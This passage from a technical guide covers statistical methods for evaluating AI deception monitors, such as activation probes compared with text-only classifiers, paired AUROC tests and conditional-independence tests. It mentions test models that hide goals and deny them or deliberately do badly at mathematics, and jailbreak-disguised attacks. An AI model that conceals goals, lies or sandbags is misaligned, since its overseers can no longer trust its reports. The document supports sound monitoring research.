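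Swapping continuous scores makes sense only if the two classifiers use a common scale. Suppose the probe's scores lie between 0 and 1 and a monitor's lie between 1 and 100, and both have an AUROC of 0.9. After random swapping, each column mixes the two scales, so about half of all pairs compare a probe score with a monitor score. In those pairs, the monitor score is higher whichever transcript is deceptive. The AUROC of each column falls to about 0.7, so the shuffled data no longer resemble the output of either classifier.

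Converting each classifier's scores to ranks puts them on a common scale without changing either AUROC, although the swap test is then only approximate. Even then, exchangeability is a stronger condition than equal AUROC. For example, one classifier might identify half the deceptive transcripts with near certainty and guess on the rest, while another is moderately good on all of them. They could have equal AUROCs without having exchangeable scores. The paired bootstrap and DeLong's test assess the difference in AUROC more directly.

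### Small evaluations and current practice

Miller's confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this approximation makes intervals too narrow on small evaluations. They simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 cases with known true accuracies. Even with 100 cases, the nominal 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

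In Bowyer and colleagues' paired comparisons, all the non-Bayesian intervals had coverage well below the stated level at small sample sizes. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start with a broad range of plausible accuracies for both models and update it using the results. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had accurate coverage at every size tested. Miller's clustered standard errors were too small when there was little data. The simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same broad distribution that it assumed. However, Bowyer and colleagues report that it generally did no worse than the normal approximation when the two distributions differed.

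They deliberately give no minimum number of cases at which the normal approximation becomes safe. For comparing classifiers, the number of disagreements is a better guide than the number of cases. Suppose an evaluation has 20 transcripts, and the probe and baseline disagree on four, with the probe right on all four. The normal interval for the probe's lead is 2.5 to 37.5 points, which excludes zero, but McNemar's exact p-value is 0.125. If the classifiers never disagreed, the normal interval would have zero width.

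The Bonett–Price interval is a simple correction that adds one win and one loss to the disagreements, and so two to the number of cases, before applying the normal formula. The interval in the 20-transcript example becomes −2.3 to 38.6 points. In the low-disagreement version with 400 transcripts, the correction barely changes the interval, from 0.8–5.2 points to 0.7–5.3.

These methods are easy to use, but few evaluations report using them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Arawjo's software selects a method based on the type and number of scores, and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Arawjo also warns against treating a language model's judgements as human labels, even when the two agree closely, because the model's remaining errors may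 favour one of the systems being compared. In AI safety, a text-based monitor could easily make the same errors as a language model that labelled the same transcripts.

Some recent papers use paired tests. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) applies methods for evaluating radiology reports to the same cases and compares the methods with a paired randomisation test. It then uses the Holm correction, a less conservative refinement of Bonferroni, to account for testing multiple pairs of methods.

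When developers publish only overall accuracy, outsiders can't run a paired test. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a benchmark with 14,042 questions, and had to treat the models as having answered separate sets of questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, each with a corrected p-value of 0.065. Chandrahas acknowledges that paired data would probably have given more power. If the correlation between models' answers were 0.5, the standard errors would be about 30% smaller and all three gaps would be significant.

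### Cases, training runs and testbeds

All these tests treat the two classifiers as fixed and account only for variation in the test cases. That is appropriate for an operator who will deploy this particular probe. A researcher who claims that one training method produces better probes than another also has to consider how much the results would change with another random seed or another sample of training data.

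Suppose the probe's lead varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points when both classifiers are retrained. In the low-disagreement version, the standard error from the choice of cases is 1.1 points, so the standard error for a claim about the training methods is √(1.1² + 1.5²), or about 1.9 points. The 95% interval, which was 0.8 to 5.2 points, widens to about −0.7 to 6.7 points. Adding test transcripts would reduce only the error from the choice of cases, but averaging over several training runs would reduce the error from retraining.

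When Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how the amount of training data affected their probes, they averaged over ten random samples of the data for each smaller training set size. Their error bars combined variation between these samples with variation between agent runs. For the main results, they trained each probe with a single random seed and resampled only the agent runs. The SHADE-Arena intervals therefore reflect how results might vary across further runs of the same 14 scenarios, but not across new scenarios or retrained probes.

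The testbed, or the set of models and questions used for evaluation, adds a third source of variation. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two probes on models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Their "axial" probe is a small transformer that uses activations from six layers, while the "Did-You-Lie" probe of Cooney and colleagues uses activations from one layer at one token.

| Testbed | Axial probe AUROC | Did-You-Lie probe AUROC | Axial probe's lead |
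|---|---|---|---|
| AuditBench (various hidden behaviours) | 0.91 | about 0.74 | about 0.17 |
| Gender (concealing knowledge of the user's gender) | 0.95 | about 0.83 | about 0.12 |
| Sandbagger (deliberately doing badly at mathematics) | 0.70 | about 0.74 | about −0.04 |

The axial probe leads on two testbeds and trails on the third. More questions per testbed would make the estimate for each one more precise but would barely help us predict the result on a fourth. Treating the three as a random sample of possible testbeds gives an average lead of 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.36. A test that swaps the two probes' names within whole testbeds can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.25 with three testbeds. Even if the same probe led on every testbed, the test would need at least six to get below 0.05.

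This comparison is also unpaired. Hollinsworth and colleagues read the Did-You-Lie results for each testbed from a published graph. The two evaluations used different questions and honest answers, and the Did-You-Lie figures are averages over two base models, while the axial figures use one. The probes also had different training data. To see how much the architecture mattered, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested single-layer linear probes trained on their own data. Across seven models, the median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe, 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe and between 0.74 and 0.86 for the linear probes, depending on the layer. Architecture could therefore explain between a little under half and all of the gap between the axial and Did-You-Lie probes.

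They also ran a properly paired comparison between the axial probe and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Both methods scored the same answers from eight models, and a paired bootstrap resampled the questions, keeping all the answers to each question together. Here too, which method scored higher depended on the model. The oracle's AUROC was higher by 0.15 to 0.19 on three models, including the sandbagger, and lower by 0.06 on one that had been trained to be optimistic in certain contexts. The other four showed no clear difference. The three differences in the oracle's favor are large compared with their uncertainty, but the one in the probe's favor has a 95% interval of −0.11 to −0.01 and probably wouldn't remain significant after a correction for eight comparisons.

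Averaging results across testbeds can hide why they differ. In the paired comparison, the axial probe's AUROC on the sandbagger was only 0.63. When Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the model's own sandbagging earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal, so its denial would not be a lie that a probe could detect.

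## Whether a classifier adds information to the baseline

An operator who already runs a text-only classifier may want to add a probe to it rather than replace it. It then matters little which of the two is more accurate. The operator needs to know whether the probe provides added information, meaning that the two scores together predict the label better than the text-only classifier's score alone.

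Let Y be the label, X the probe's score and Z the baseline's score. The null hypothesis is

P(Y = deceptive | X, Z) = P(Y = deceptive | Z).

Statisticians call this conditional independence of Y and X given Z. It means that among transcripts with the same baseline score, the deceptive and honest ones have the same distribution of probe scores. The hypothesis conditions on the baseline's score, not the full text. As noted earlier, no probe could add information to the full text, but a baseline that reduces a transcript to one number discards most of that information, and a probe may recover some of it.

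### How a weaker classifier can help

This null hypothesis differs from equal performance, which the paired tests in the previous section address. Suppose a baseline has an AUROC of 0.90 and a probe has an AUROC of 0.70, and that within each class their scores are independent of each other and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If D is the gap between a score's class averages, its AUROC is Φ(D/√2), so the gap is 1.81 for the baseline and 0.74 for the probe.

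The best combination weights each score by its gap. The combined score then has a gap of 1.81² + 0.74² and an equal variance, so the gap is √(1.81² + 0.74²) = 1.96 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.917. At an FPR of 1%, the combination catches 36% of deceptive transcripts, compared with 30% for the baseline alone, even though the probe by itself performs worse than the baseline.

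If the scores have a correlation of *r* within each class, the square of the combined gap becomes

(D₁² + D₂² − 2*r*D₁D₂)/(1 − *r*²).

At *r* = 0.41, this equals the baseline's D₁², and the probe adds nothing. At *r* = 0.8, the probe is useful again and raises the combined AUROC to 0.937, but the best combination now subtracts a multiple of the probe's score. For example, both scores might rise with transcript length, and subtracting the probe's score removes much of that shared error. Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.5, which detects no deception itself, would raise the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.93 in this way at *r* = 0.5, so added information doesn't prove that a probe detects deception.

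A classifier can also outperform the baseline without adding information. For example, a monitor might give deceptive transcripts either very high or very low scores, and a probe's score might be the distance between the monitor's score and the midpoint of the monitor's scale. The probe would have the higher AUROC, but anyone with the monitor's score could calculate the probe's.

The invented evaluation shows the difference between the two null hypotheses. In the high-disagreement version, McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 0.2, which is weak evidence that the probe is more accurate. If each classifier's errors fall equally on deceptive and honest transcripts, the probe's decisions break down as follows.

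| Text-only classifier's decision | Deceptive transcripts that the probe flags | Honest transcripts that the probe flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 145 of 160 (91%) | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Not flagged | 21 of 40 (53%) | 15 of 160 (9%) |

In both rows, the two percentages differ by more than 40 points. If the probe added nothing to the text-only classifier's decision, they would differ only by chance.

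### A probe and a language model in a cascade

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They also prompted language models, including Flash itself, to classify the same requests. They tested a probe and a language model together in a cascade, which treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to the language model if the score is in between.

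The main measure was a weighted average of error rates over nine test datasets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash's error was 2.04% and the selected probe's was 2.64%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's inference cost.

The cascade's lower error requires the probe to add information to Flash's verdict, but its lower cost does not, since a probe that merely predicted the verdict could still handle the easy requests for less. If the label were independent of the probe's score given Flash's verdict, no rule using the probe could have lower expected error than the best rule based on the verdict alone, which here is to follow the verdict. The cascade overrules Flash only where the probe is confident, and it can improve on Flash if the probe is right more often than Flash in those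 disagreements, weighted by how serious an error would be.

The results on separate datasets suggest that the probe and Flash make different mistakes. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash, and 3.0% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, compared with 6.1%. But it missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash. Part of the probe's advantage may come from a lower threshold for flagging, since it also raised more false alarms on ordinary traffic.

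The evidence that the cascade beats Flash is weaker than the headline result suggests. Kramár and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals overlap at most settings. They also plotted the curve by varying the thresholds and measuring the error on test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter, but the lowest point on the curve is still the best of several test results. The comparison also uses only Flash's yes-or-no verdict, and a graded confidence score from Flash might already contain some of the information the probe adds.

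### Shuffling labels among similar cases

An analyst can test the null hypothesis on the decisions in the table by shuffling the labels within each row. This preserves the relationship between the labels and the text-only classifier's decisions, but removes any further relationship between the labels and the probe's decisions. Across shuffles, the probe flags an average of 138.4 deceptive transcripts, with a standard deviation of 3.1. With the original labels, it flags 166, about 9 standard deviations more.

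In the low-disagreement version, with errors again split equally between the classes, the real count is 6.9 standard deviations above the average. The high-disagreement version therefore gives stronger evidence that the probe adds information, even though it gives weaker evidence that the probe beats the baseline. A probe that often disagrees with the baseline has more chances to correct it.

A continuous baseline score needs an extra step, because each transcript may have a score of its own.

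1. Sort the transcripts by baseline score and divide them into bins.
2. Compute a test statistic, such as the total of the probe's scores over all deceptive transcripts.
3. Shuffle the labels within each bin and recompute the statistic, M times.
4. Calculate the p-value with the usual Monte Carlo formula.

The analyst doesn't need a model of the probe's scores, or of how the label depends on the baseline's score. But the test assumes that labels are exchangeable within each bin, so the baseline's score must have almost no relationship with the label among transcripts in the same bin. Wide bins violate this assumption because the deceptive transcripts in a bin still tend to have the higher baseline scores. Suppose the baseline has an AUROC of 0.90 with normal scores, and the "probe" is an exact copy of it. With the 400 transcripts in five equal bins, a one-sided test at 0.05 would wrongly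 find added information about 90% of the time. With 20 bins, the rate falls to about 20%, still far above the intended 5%.

Narrower bins reduce the problem but also lower the test's power, because a bin whose transcripts all have the same label contributes nothing to the test. Power falls further if labels can be shuffled only within a scenario family, since splitting a family of 20 transcripts into five bins leaves only four per bin.

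### Redrawing the probe's score

The conditional randomisation test, which Candès and colleagues proposed in *Panning for Gold* (2016), avoids bins by keeping the labels fixed and simulating the probe's scores.

1. Compute a statistic that measures how useful the probe's score is, such as the improvement in a regression's predictions when the analyst adds X to Z.
2. For each transcript, draw a new probe score from the distribution of X given that transcript's baseline score, ignoring the label.
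3. Recompute the statistic with the new scores, fitting the regression again.
4. Repeat M times and calculate the p-value with the usual formula.

If the null hypothesis is true, the probe's score does not depend on the label once the baseline's score is known. The real scores and the redrawn ones then come from the same distribution, so the real statistic is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. This holds for any statistic and any relationship between the label and the two scores that is consistent with the null hypothesis.

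Redrawing the probe's decisions in the table means flagging each transcript at random, with probability 82% if the text-only classifier flagged it and 18% if it didn't. These are the rates at which the probe flagged the two groups. This flags 138.4 deceptive transcripts on average, the same as shuffling, but with a standard deviation of 5.4, because the total number of flags now varies too. The probe actually flagged 166, which is 5.1 standard deviations above the average.

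This approach requires the analyst to know the distribution of X given Z. *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) describes it as making as many assumptions as possible about the predictors and as few as possible about the outcome. Simulating labels from a fitted baseline model does the reverse, assuming more about the outcome and less about the predictors. In the coin example, the biases were estimated from the evaluation data, so the p-value is only approximate.

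That trade can suit AI monitoring, because estimating the distribution of X given Z requires no labels. An operator can run both classifiers on a large number of unlabelled transcripts. Under the null hypothesis, deceptive and honest transcripts with the same baseline score have the same distribution of probe scores, so it doesn't matter if nearly all the unlabelled transcripts are honest. But they must otherwise resemble the transcripts in the evaluation. If they are much shorter, for example, the two scores may be related differently.

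A poor model of the probe's scores can cause false rejections. Suppose the probe's score X is the square of Z plus a little noise, and deception is most common at both extremes of Z. The probe then adds almost nothing once Z is modeled correctly. But if the analyst redraws X from a straight-line model, the redrawn scores lack the curve, so the real scores will improve a regression that is linear in Z much more than the redrawn ones do.

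### Why no test works everywhere

Both tests rely on an assumption beyond the null hypothesis. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that this is unavoidable when the baseline's score is continuous. If a test rejects no more than 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X adds nothing to Z, it also rejects no more than 5% of the time for every distribution in which X does add something. Such a test is no better at detecting added information than rejecting at random 5% of the time. Larger samples don't help, and neither does restricting the scores to a bounded range.

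The proof stores each transcript's probe score in the last digits of its baseline score. For example, if a transcript has a baseline score of 0.73 and a probe score of 0.41, its new baseline score is 0.7300000041. The probe adds nothing to the new baseline score, so the null hypothesis is true. But each baseline score has changed by less than a hundred-millionth, so the two datasets are almost identical, and a test that usually rejects on the original data will usually also reject, wrongly, on the altered data. Shah and Peters use binary digits and add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous, but the idea is the same.

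Testing ordinary independence does not have this problem, because shuffling all the labels gives a valid test for any distribution. The difficulty arises only because the conditioning variable is continuous. It remains even when the label is binary, but disappears if the baseline gives only a few distinct scores. If a monitor rates transcripts from 1 to 10, an analyst can shuffle the labels among transcripts with the same rating, without further assumptions about how the ratings relate to the labels. Storing a continuous score to a fixed number of decimal places does not solve the problem, because 400 transcripts may still have 400 different scores.

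An analyst can reasonably assume that the chance of deception changes gradually with the baseline's score, because no real text-only classifier encodes a probe's score in the later decimal places of its own. This assumption excludes the distributions used in the proof and makes tests within narrow bins of the baseline's score approximately valid. An analyst who knows the distribution of the probe's score given the baseline's score can also use the conditional randomisation test.

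Shah and Peters propose a third assumption, which is that the analyst can predict both the probe's score and the label reasonably well from the baseline's score. Their test, the generalised covariance measure, uses two regressions. One predicts X from Z and the other predicts Y from Z, with the label coded as 0 or 1. For each transcript, the analyst multiplies the two prediction errors together to get a product R. With *n* transcripts, the test statistic is

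T = √*n* × (average of R)/(standard deviation of R),

and under the null hypothesis it is approximately standard normal. A large positive T means that transcripts with higher probe scores than the baseline predicts also tend to be deceptive more often than it predicts. For the decisions in the table, the regressions are just the averages within each row, and T is 6.5.

Small errors in the two regressions add little bias because the bias depends on the product of their errors. Roughly, the product of the two mean squared errors must be much smaller than 1/*n*. With 400 transcripts and typical errors of 0.1 in each regression, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, well below 1/400 = 0.0025. A less accurate regression for the label can be acceptable if the one for the probe's score is very accurate.

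The test can miss some kinds of added information. If high probe scores indicate deception among transcripts with high baseline scores but honesty among those with low ones, the products of the two prediction errors may cancel out. A test for any dependence between the errors would be more sensitive, but it could reject even when the probe adds nothing, because both errors might be larger at certain baseline scores and therefore dependent.

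### Comparing models with and without the probe

Analysts often test whether a classifier adds information to the baseline by fitting two logistic regressions to the evaluation data. The first predicts the label from the baseline's score, and the second predicts it from the baseline's and the classifier's scores. They then compare the two models' AUROCs with DeLong's test. The first model is nested in the second because it is the second model with the coefficient on the classifier's score fixed at zero.

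Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, showed that when the added predictor is unrelated to the outcome, the difference in AUROC doesn't follow the normal distribution that DeLong's test assumes. In *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011) traced the failure to two effects of fitting the models to the same data. All the cases influence the fitted coefficients, so their predicted scores aren't independent of one another. The regression also makes the probe's coefficient positive if the probe's score happens to be higher for deceptive transcripts, and negative if it happens to be lower. As a result, adding a useless probe usually raises the AUROC, whereas DeLong's test assumes it would lower the AUROC half the time.

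DeLong's test rejects too rarely when it is used to check whether a predictor adds information to a baseline. In simulations by Seshan and colleagues with a useless added predictor, it was typically significant at the 0.05 level in one of 5,000 datasets, when 250 would be expected. It also missed real effects. With 500 cases, two independent predictors and a gap of 0.3 standard deviations on each, it detected the added predictor 39% of the time. The Wald test, which divides the added predictor's coefficient by its standard error, detected it 91% of the time.

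A larger sample doesn't help because the AUROC is at its peak when the true coefficient is zero and the smaller model is already the best possible. Near a peak, a small error in a coefficient changes the AUROC roughly in proportion to the square of the error. Errors in coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the difference in AUROC shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, much faster than DeLong's test allows for. In *Inference on the Difference of AUCs Based on Fitted Values*, Michael derives the correct distribution under general conditions as a combination of products of normal variables.

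An analyst can avoid all this by testing the coefficient with a Wald or likelihood ratio test, as *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* recommends. Seshan and colleagues also constructed a valid permutation test for the difference in AUROC. They predicted the new score from the old one by linear regression, shuffled the prediction errors among cases, added them back to the predictions and refitted both models. This test had about the same power as the Wald test, so they saw no particular advantage in using it.

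The Wald test also needs a correct model. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of deception are linear in the baseline's score, Z. If the true relationship is curved, and the probe's score is a curved function of Z, the probe's coefficient may be far from zero even though the probe adds no information. Including a curved term in both models, such as Z², guards against this.

Fitting the models on separate training data removes the dependence between cases, but researchers disagree about whether DeLong's test is then appropriate. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* argues that the test was designed for two fixed models and an independent test set, and that it doesn't matter whether the models are nested. Seshan and colleagues object that even a useless probe gets a fitted coefficient that isn't exactly zero, which adds noise to the baseline's score.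 The combined score's true AUROC is then slightly lower than the baseline's, so the hypothesis of equal AUROC is false even though the hypothesis of no added information is true. In their simulations, the rejection rate on separate test data ranged from 2% to 9%.

The two positions apply to different questions. An operator deciding whether to deploy a combined monitor should care about its AUROC, including the effects of noise, and DeLong's test on new data is suitable. A researcher asking whether the probe's score adds information to the baseline should test for that directly, because a combination fitted to too few cases could fail to beat the baseline even if the score does add information.

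### When the baseline is a noisy measurement

Suppose deceptive transcripts differ from honest ones only in having a more apologetic tone, by 1.5 standard deviations on average. The text-only classifier measures tone, but with random error as large as the variation in tone within each class. Its AUROC is 0.77. The probe also measures only tone, but the standard deviation of its error is half as large, and its AUROC is 0.83. The best combination of the two has an AUROC of slightly over 0.83, so the probe adds a good deal to the text-only classifier even though both measure the same surface feature.

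The probe can add information even if it is less accurate than the text-only classifier. If its error were twice as large, its AUROC would be only 0.68. But because the two errors are independent, averaging the two scores, with four times as much weight on the text-only classifier's, would still raise the AUROC from 0.773 to 0.785.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe the same problem in the social sciences. In their example, hot days increase both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which are otherwise unrelated. Each simulation covered 120 days and included people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, meaning real temperature accounted for 40% of the variance in the ratings. After controlling for these ratings, ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of simulations.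 In the one dataset they show in detail, the correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. It fell to 0.33 after controlling for the ratings and to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature.

A larger sample makes this mistake more likely, because it gives the test more power to detect the part of the feature that the baseline missed. In another calculation, Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measures of the same quantity, each with a reliability of 0.8. The quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, both measures make a significant separate contribution more than 65% of the time, so a researcher could easily conclude that they measure different things.

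In the example about tone, a test is correct to reject conditional independence, because the probe adds information to the text-only classifier's score. An operator who wants better detection can use the probe. But the rejection doesn't show that the probe detects something other than tone. Conditional independence given a noisy baseline is too weak a null hypothesis to test that claim, even with narrower bins or a perfect model of the probe's scores.

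The simplest remedy is to condition on the feature itself. An analyst who suspects that a probe responds to length can count the words in each transcript and use that count alongside the text-only classifier's score. Tone can't be measured this directly, so for features like it, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend modeling the measurement error explicitly and repeating the analysis for a range of assumed reliabilities.

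In the example, the probe's score rises by 0.5 within each class for every unit of the text-only classifier's score. The text-only classifier's average is 1.5 units higher for deceptive transcripts, so if the probe added nothing, its average should be 0.75 higher. It is 1.5 higher, which leaves 0.75 unexplained. But random error in the text-only score flattens the slope, and dividing the slope by that score's reliability corrects for this. The true reliability within each class is 0.5, which gives a corrected slope of 1 and an expected gap of 1.5, so tone explains the probe's whole gap. An analyst who assumed a reliability of 0.8 would expect a gap of 0.94 and attribute the remaining 0.56 to something beyond tone.

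Part of a text-only classifier's error comes from limited training data. Developers can estimate that part by training two copies on separate halves of the data and measuring how closely their scores agree within each class. The baseline can still be noisy when the scores agree closely, because word counts may capture tone poorly no matter how many transcripts the classifier learns from, and both copies would then make the same errors.

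## Null models fitted to the evaluation data

The conditional randomisation test keeps the labels and redraws the probe's scores. An analyst can also keep both classifiers' scores and redraw the labels from a model of how the label depends on the baseline's score. The model's parameters are unknown, so the analyst estimates them from the evaluation data, and the resulting model is called a fitted null. Fitted nulls work with many statistics and designs that no shuffle can handle, but their p-values also depend on the form of the model and on how the analyst treats the estimates.

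### Redrawing the labels

The parametric bootstrap test compares two logistic regressions. The null model predicts the log-odds of deception from the baseline's score Z alone, as *a* + *b*Z. The larger model adds the probe's score X, as *a* + *b*Z + *c*X. The test measures each model's fit by its log-likelihood, the sum over all transcripts of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the transcript's actual label.

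1. Fit both models to the real labels and record the gain in log-likelihood from adding the probe's score.
2. Use the fitted null model to calculate each transcript's probability of being deceptive.
3. Keep every X and Z, and draw a new label for each transcript by tossing a coin with that probability.
4. Refit both models to the new labels and record the gain again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 M times, and rank the real gain among the simulated ones with the usual Monte Carlo formula.

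Even a useless probe produces some gain, because the larger model can always match the smaller one by setting *c* to zero and usually fits slightly better. In large samples, this gain averages about 0.5 and exceeds 1.92 in 5% of datasets. Refitting both models on every draw includes the same effect in the simulated gains.

In the high-disagreement version of the invented evaluation, 160 of the 200 transcripts that the text-only classifier flags are deceptive, as are 40 of the 200 it doesn't flag. The null model therefore gives flagged transcripts an 80% probability of being deceptive and unflagged ones 20%, and its log-likelihood is −200.2. Adding the probe's decisions raises the log-likelihood to −166.5, a gain of 33.6. Fewer than one simulated dataset in 100,000 would produce a gain of even 10, so the p-value will be the smallest that M allows.

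With 400 transcripts and one extra coefficient, an ordinary likelihood ratio test gives nearly the same answer without simulation. The bootstrap is more useful when no formula exists for the null distribution. If the developers chose the probe from 40 layers, the analyst can fit 40 larger models to each set of simulated labels and keep the largest gain. Drawing labels from the baseline model corrects for this search under the null hypothesis that no candidate adds information to the baseline, whereas shuffling all the labels corrects for it only under the null hypothesis that no candidate has any skill.

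Formulas also fail for mixture models, in which each observation belongs to one of several hidden groups. An analyst would need such a model to test whether deceptive transcripts fall into two groups, such as planned lies and improvised ones. Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the distance at which narwhal respond to disturbance* that likelihood ratio tests lack their usual large-sample distribution for mixtures. Bootstrap versions of the tests are adequate but take a lot of computation, because each draw requires refitting the models.

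Like shuffling individual labels, the coin tosses in step 3 don't reproduce any clustering of labels within scenario families. If each family is entirely deceptive or entirely honest, and the probe's scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.1 but add nothing to the baseline, a test at a cut-off of 0.05 will wrongly find added information about 25% of the time.

### Letting accuracy vary between families

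The beta-binomial model is a fitted null for clustered counts. It draws an accuracy for each family from a beta distribution, then draws the family's number of correct decisions from a binomial distribution with that accuracy. If the average accuracy is μ and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the beta distribution has parameters μ(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − μ)(1/ρ − 1). For μ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.1, these are 7.2 and 1.8, and the standard deviation of accuracy across families is 12.6 percentage points. The resulting count has the variance given by the design effect.

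A beta-binomial null is useful when someone has published a baseline's accuracy but not its decisions on each transcript, because a paired test needs those decisions. Suppose an operator knows only that the text-only classifier was right on 80% of a different set of 400 transcripts, also in 20 families. The operator's probe is right on 332 of 400. The p-value for the probe's lead depends on how much variation the null model includes.

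| Null model | Standard deviation of the simulated count or lead | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of exactly 80%, independent decisions | 8.0 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy of exactly 80% on average, with ρ = 0.1 within families | 13.6 | 0.20 |
| A common accuracy for both classifiers, with ρ = 0.1 and both counts simulated | 18.7 | 0.27 |

In the third row, the null hypothesis is that the classifiers have the same long-run accuracy, which the operator estimates from both sets together as 652/800, or 81.5%. The simulation draws a count of correct classifications for each classifier and records the lead. Including the baseline's sampling error raises the p-value because some of the lead may come from the text-only classifier scoring below its long-run accuracy by chance.

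Paired data would change these figures. When both classifiers label the same 400 transcripts, the one-sided version of McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.006 if disagreement is low and 0.10 if it is high, without adjusting for families. An analyst who has the individual decisions should therefore use them.

The intraclass correlation is also an estimate, and it is imprecise because it is based on just 20 families. If the true design effect is 2.9, estimates from about 1.4 to 5.0 would not be unusual. Using design effects in that range in the second row would give p-values from 0.11 to 0.26.

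### Drawing scores from normal distributions

A common fitted null for AUROC simulates the classifiers' scores. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the baseline 0.87 on 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts. If each classifier's scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, these AUROCs correspond to gaps of 1.81 and 1.59 between the class averages. To make the null hypothesis true, the analyst gives both classifiers the average gap, 1.70, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.886. The analyst then draws a pair of scores for each simulated transcript, with the same within-class correlation as the real scores, and recomputes the difference in AUROC.

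If the correlation between the two scores is 0.5, the simulated differences have a standard deviation of about 0.017, and a lead of 0.03 has a two-sided p-value of 0.08. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the standard deviation to 0.008 and the p-value to 0.0003. Ignoring the pairing and drawing the two scores independently gives a standard deviation of 0.023 and a p-value of 0.19.

This works if some increasing transformation of each classifier's scores makes them normal within each class, with equal spread in both. The raw scores don't have to be normal, because AUROC depends only on their order.

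The assumption of normal scores matters much more for detection at very low false positive rates than for AUROC. Under that assumption, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 would catch 10% of deceptive transcripts at an FPR of 0.1%. If one honest transcript in 200 instead comes from an unusual group whose scores average four standard deviations higher, the AUROC falls by only about 0.004. But keeping the FPR at 0.1% then requires such a high threshold that the classifier catches only about 0.1% of deceptive transcripts. An evaluation with 200 honest transcripts might contain one such transcript or none, so the 10% estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

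### Why a fitted null can be too hard to reject

An analyst can never use a probe's accuracy to reject a null model fitted to that same accuracy. If the analyst sets the null accuracy to the observed 83% and simulates 400 decisions, the simulated counts of correct decisions centre on the observed count, 332, and the p-value is about 0.5. Even if the probe were right on 399 of the 400 transcripts, the null accuracy would rise to 99.75% and the p-value would be 0.74. The analyst can still use such a model to test a different property, such as whether the probe's errors cluster in families more than independent errors would.

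The same thing happens in a weaker form whenever the data used to calculate the test statistic also influence the null model. An analyst calculates a plug-in p-value by estimating the unknown parameters and treating the estimates as the true values. The parametric bootstrap does this by simulation. *P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) shows how badly a plug-in p-value can behave, using an example in which the observations are normal with mean zero and unknown variance, and the test statistic is the absolute value of their mean.

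Suppose a probe leads a baseline by 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 and 10.1 percentage points on four testbeds. Under the null hypothesis the true mean lead is zero, so the analyst estimates the standard deviation from the leads' distances from zero, which gives 10. The average of four draws from that distribution has a standard deviation of 5. The observed average of 10 is therefore two standard deviations from zero, and the two-sided p-value is 0.046. Larger leads would not reduce the p-value, because they would increase the estimated standard deviation in proportion. Bayarri and Berger point out that with four observations this p-value can't fall below 0.046, however strong the evidence.

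Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000), in *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models*, worked out when this happens in large samples for test statistics that are approximately normal. The analyst compares the observed statistic with the average predicted by the fitted null model. If that average depends on the estimated parameters, chance variation that raises the observed statistic tends to raise the prediction too. If the two have correlation *R* under the null hypothesis, the standardised difference has a standard deviation of √(1 − *R*²) instead of the 1 the analyst expects, so large differences are rarer than the p-value implies.

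A test with this property is conservative. At a one-sided cut-off of 0.05, the formula gives a false rejection rate of 2.9% when *R* = 0.5 and less than 0.01% when *R* = 0.9. The test also has less power. When a correctly calibrated version would detect an effect 80% of the time, the plug-in version detects it 72% of the time at *R* = 0.5 and 10% at *R* = 0.9. In a regression example from Robins and colleagues, *R* is the correlation between the predictor in the null model and the predictor under test. For a monitor, those would be the baseline's score and the probe's score, so the test would be weakest for probes whose scores correlate most strongly with the baseline's.

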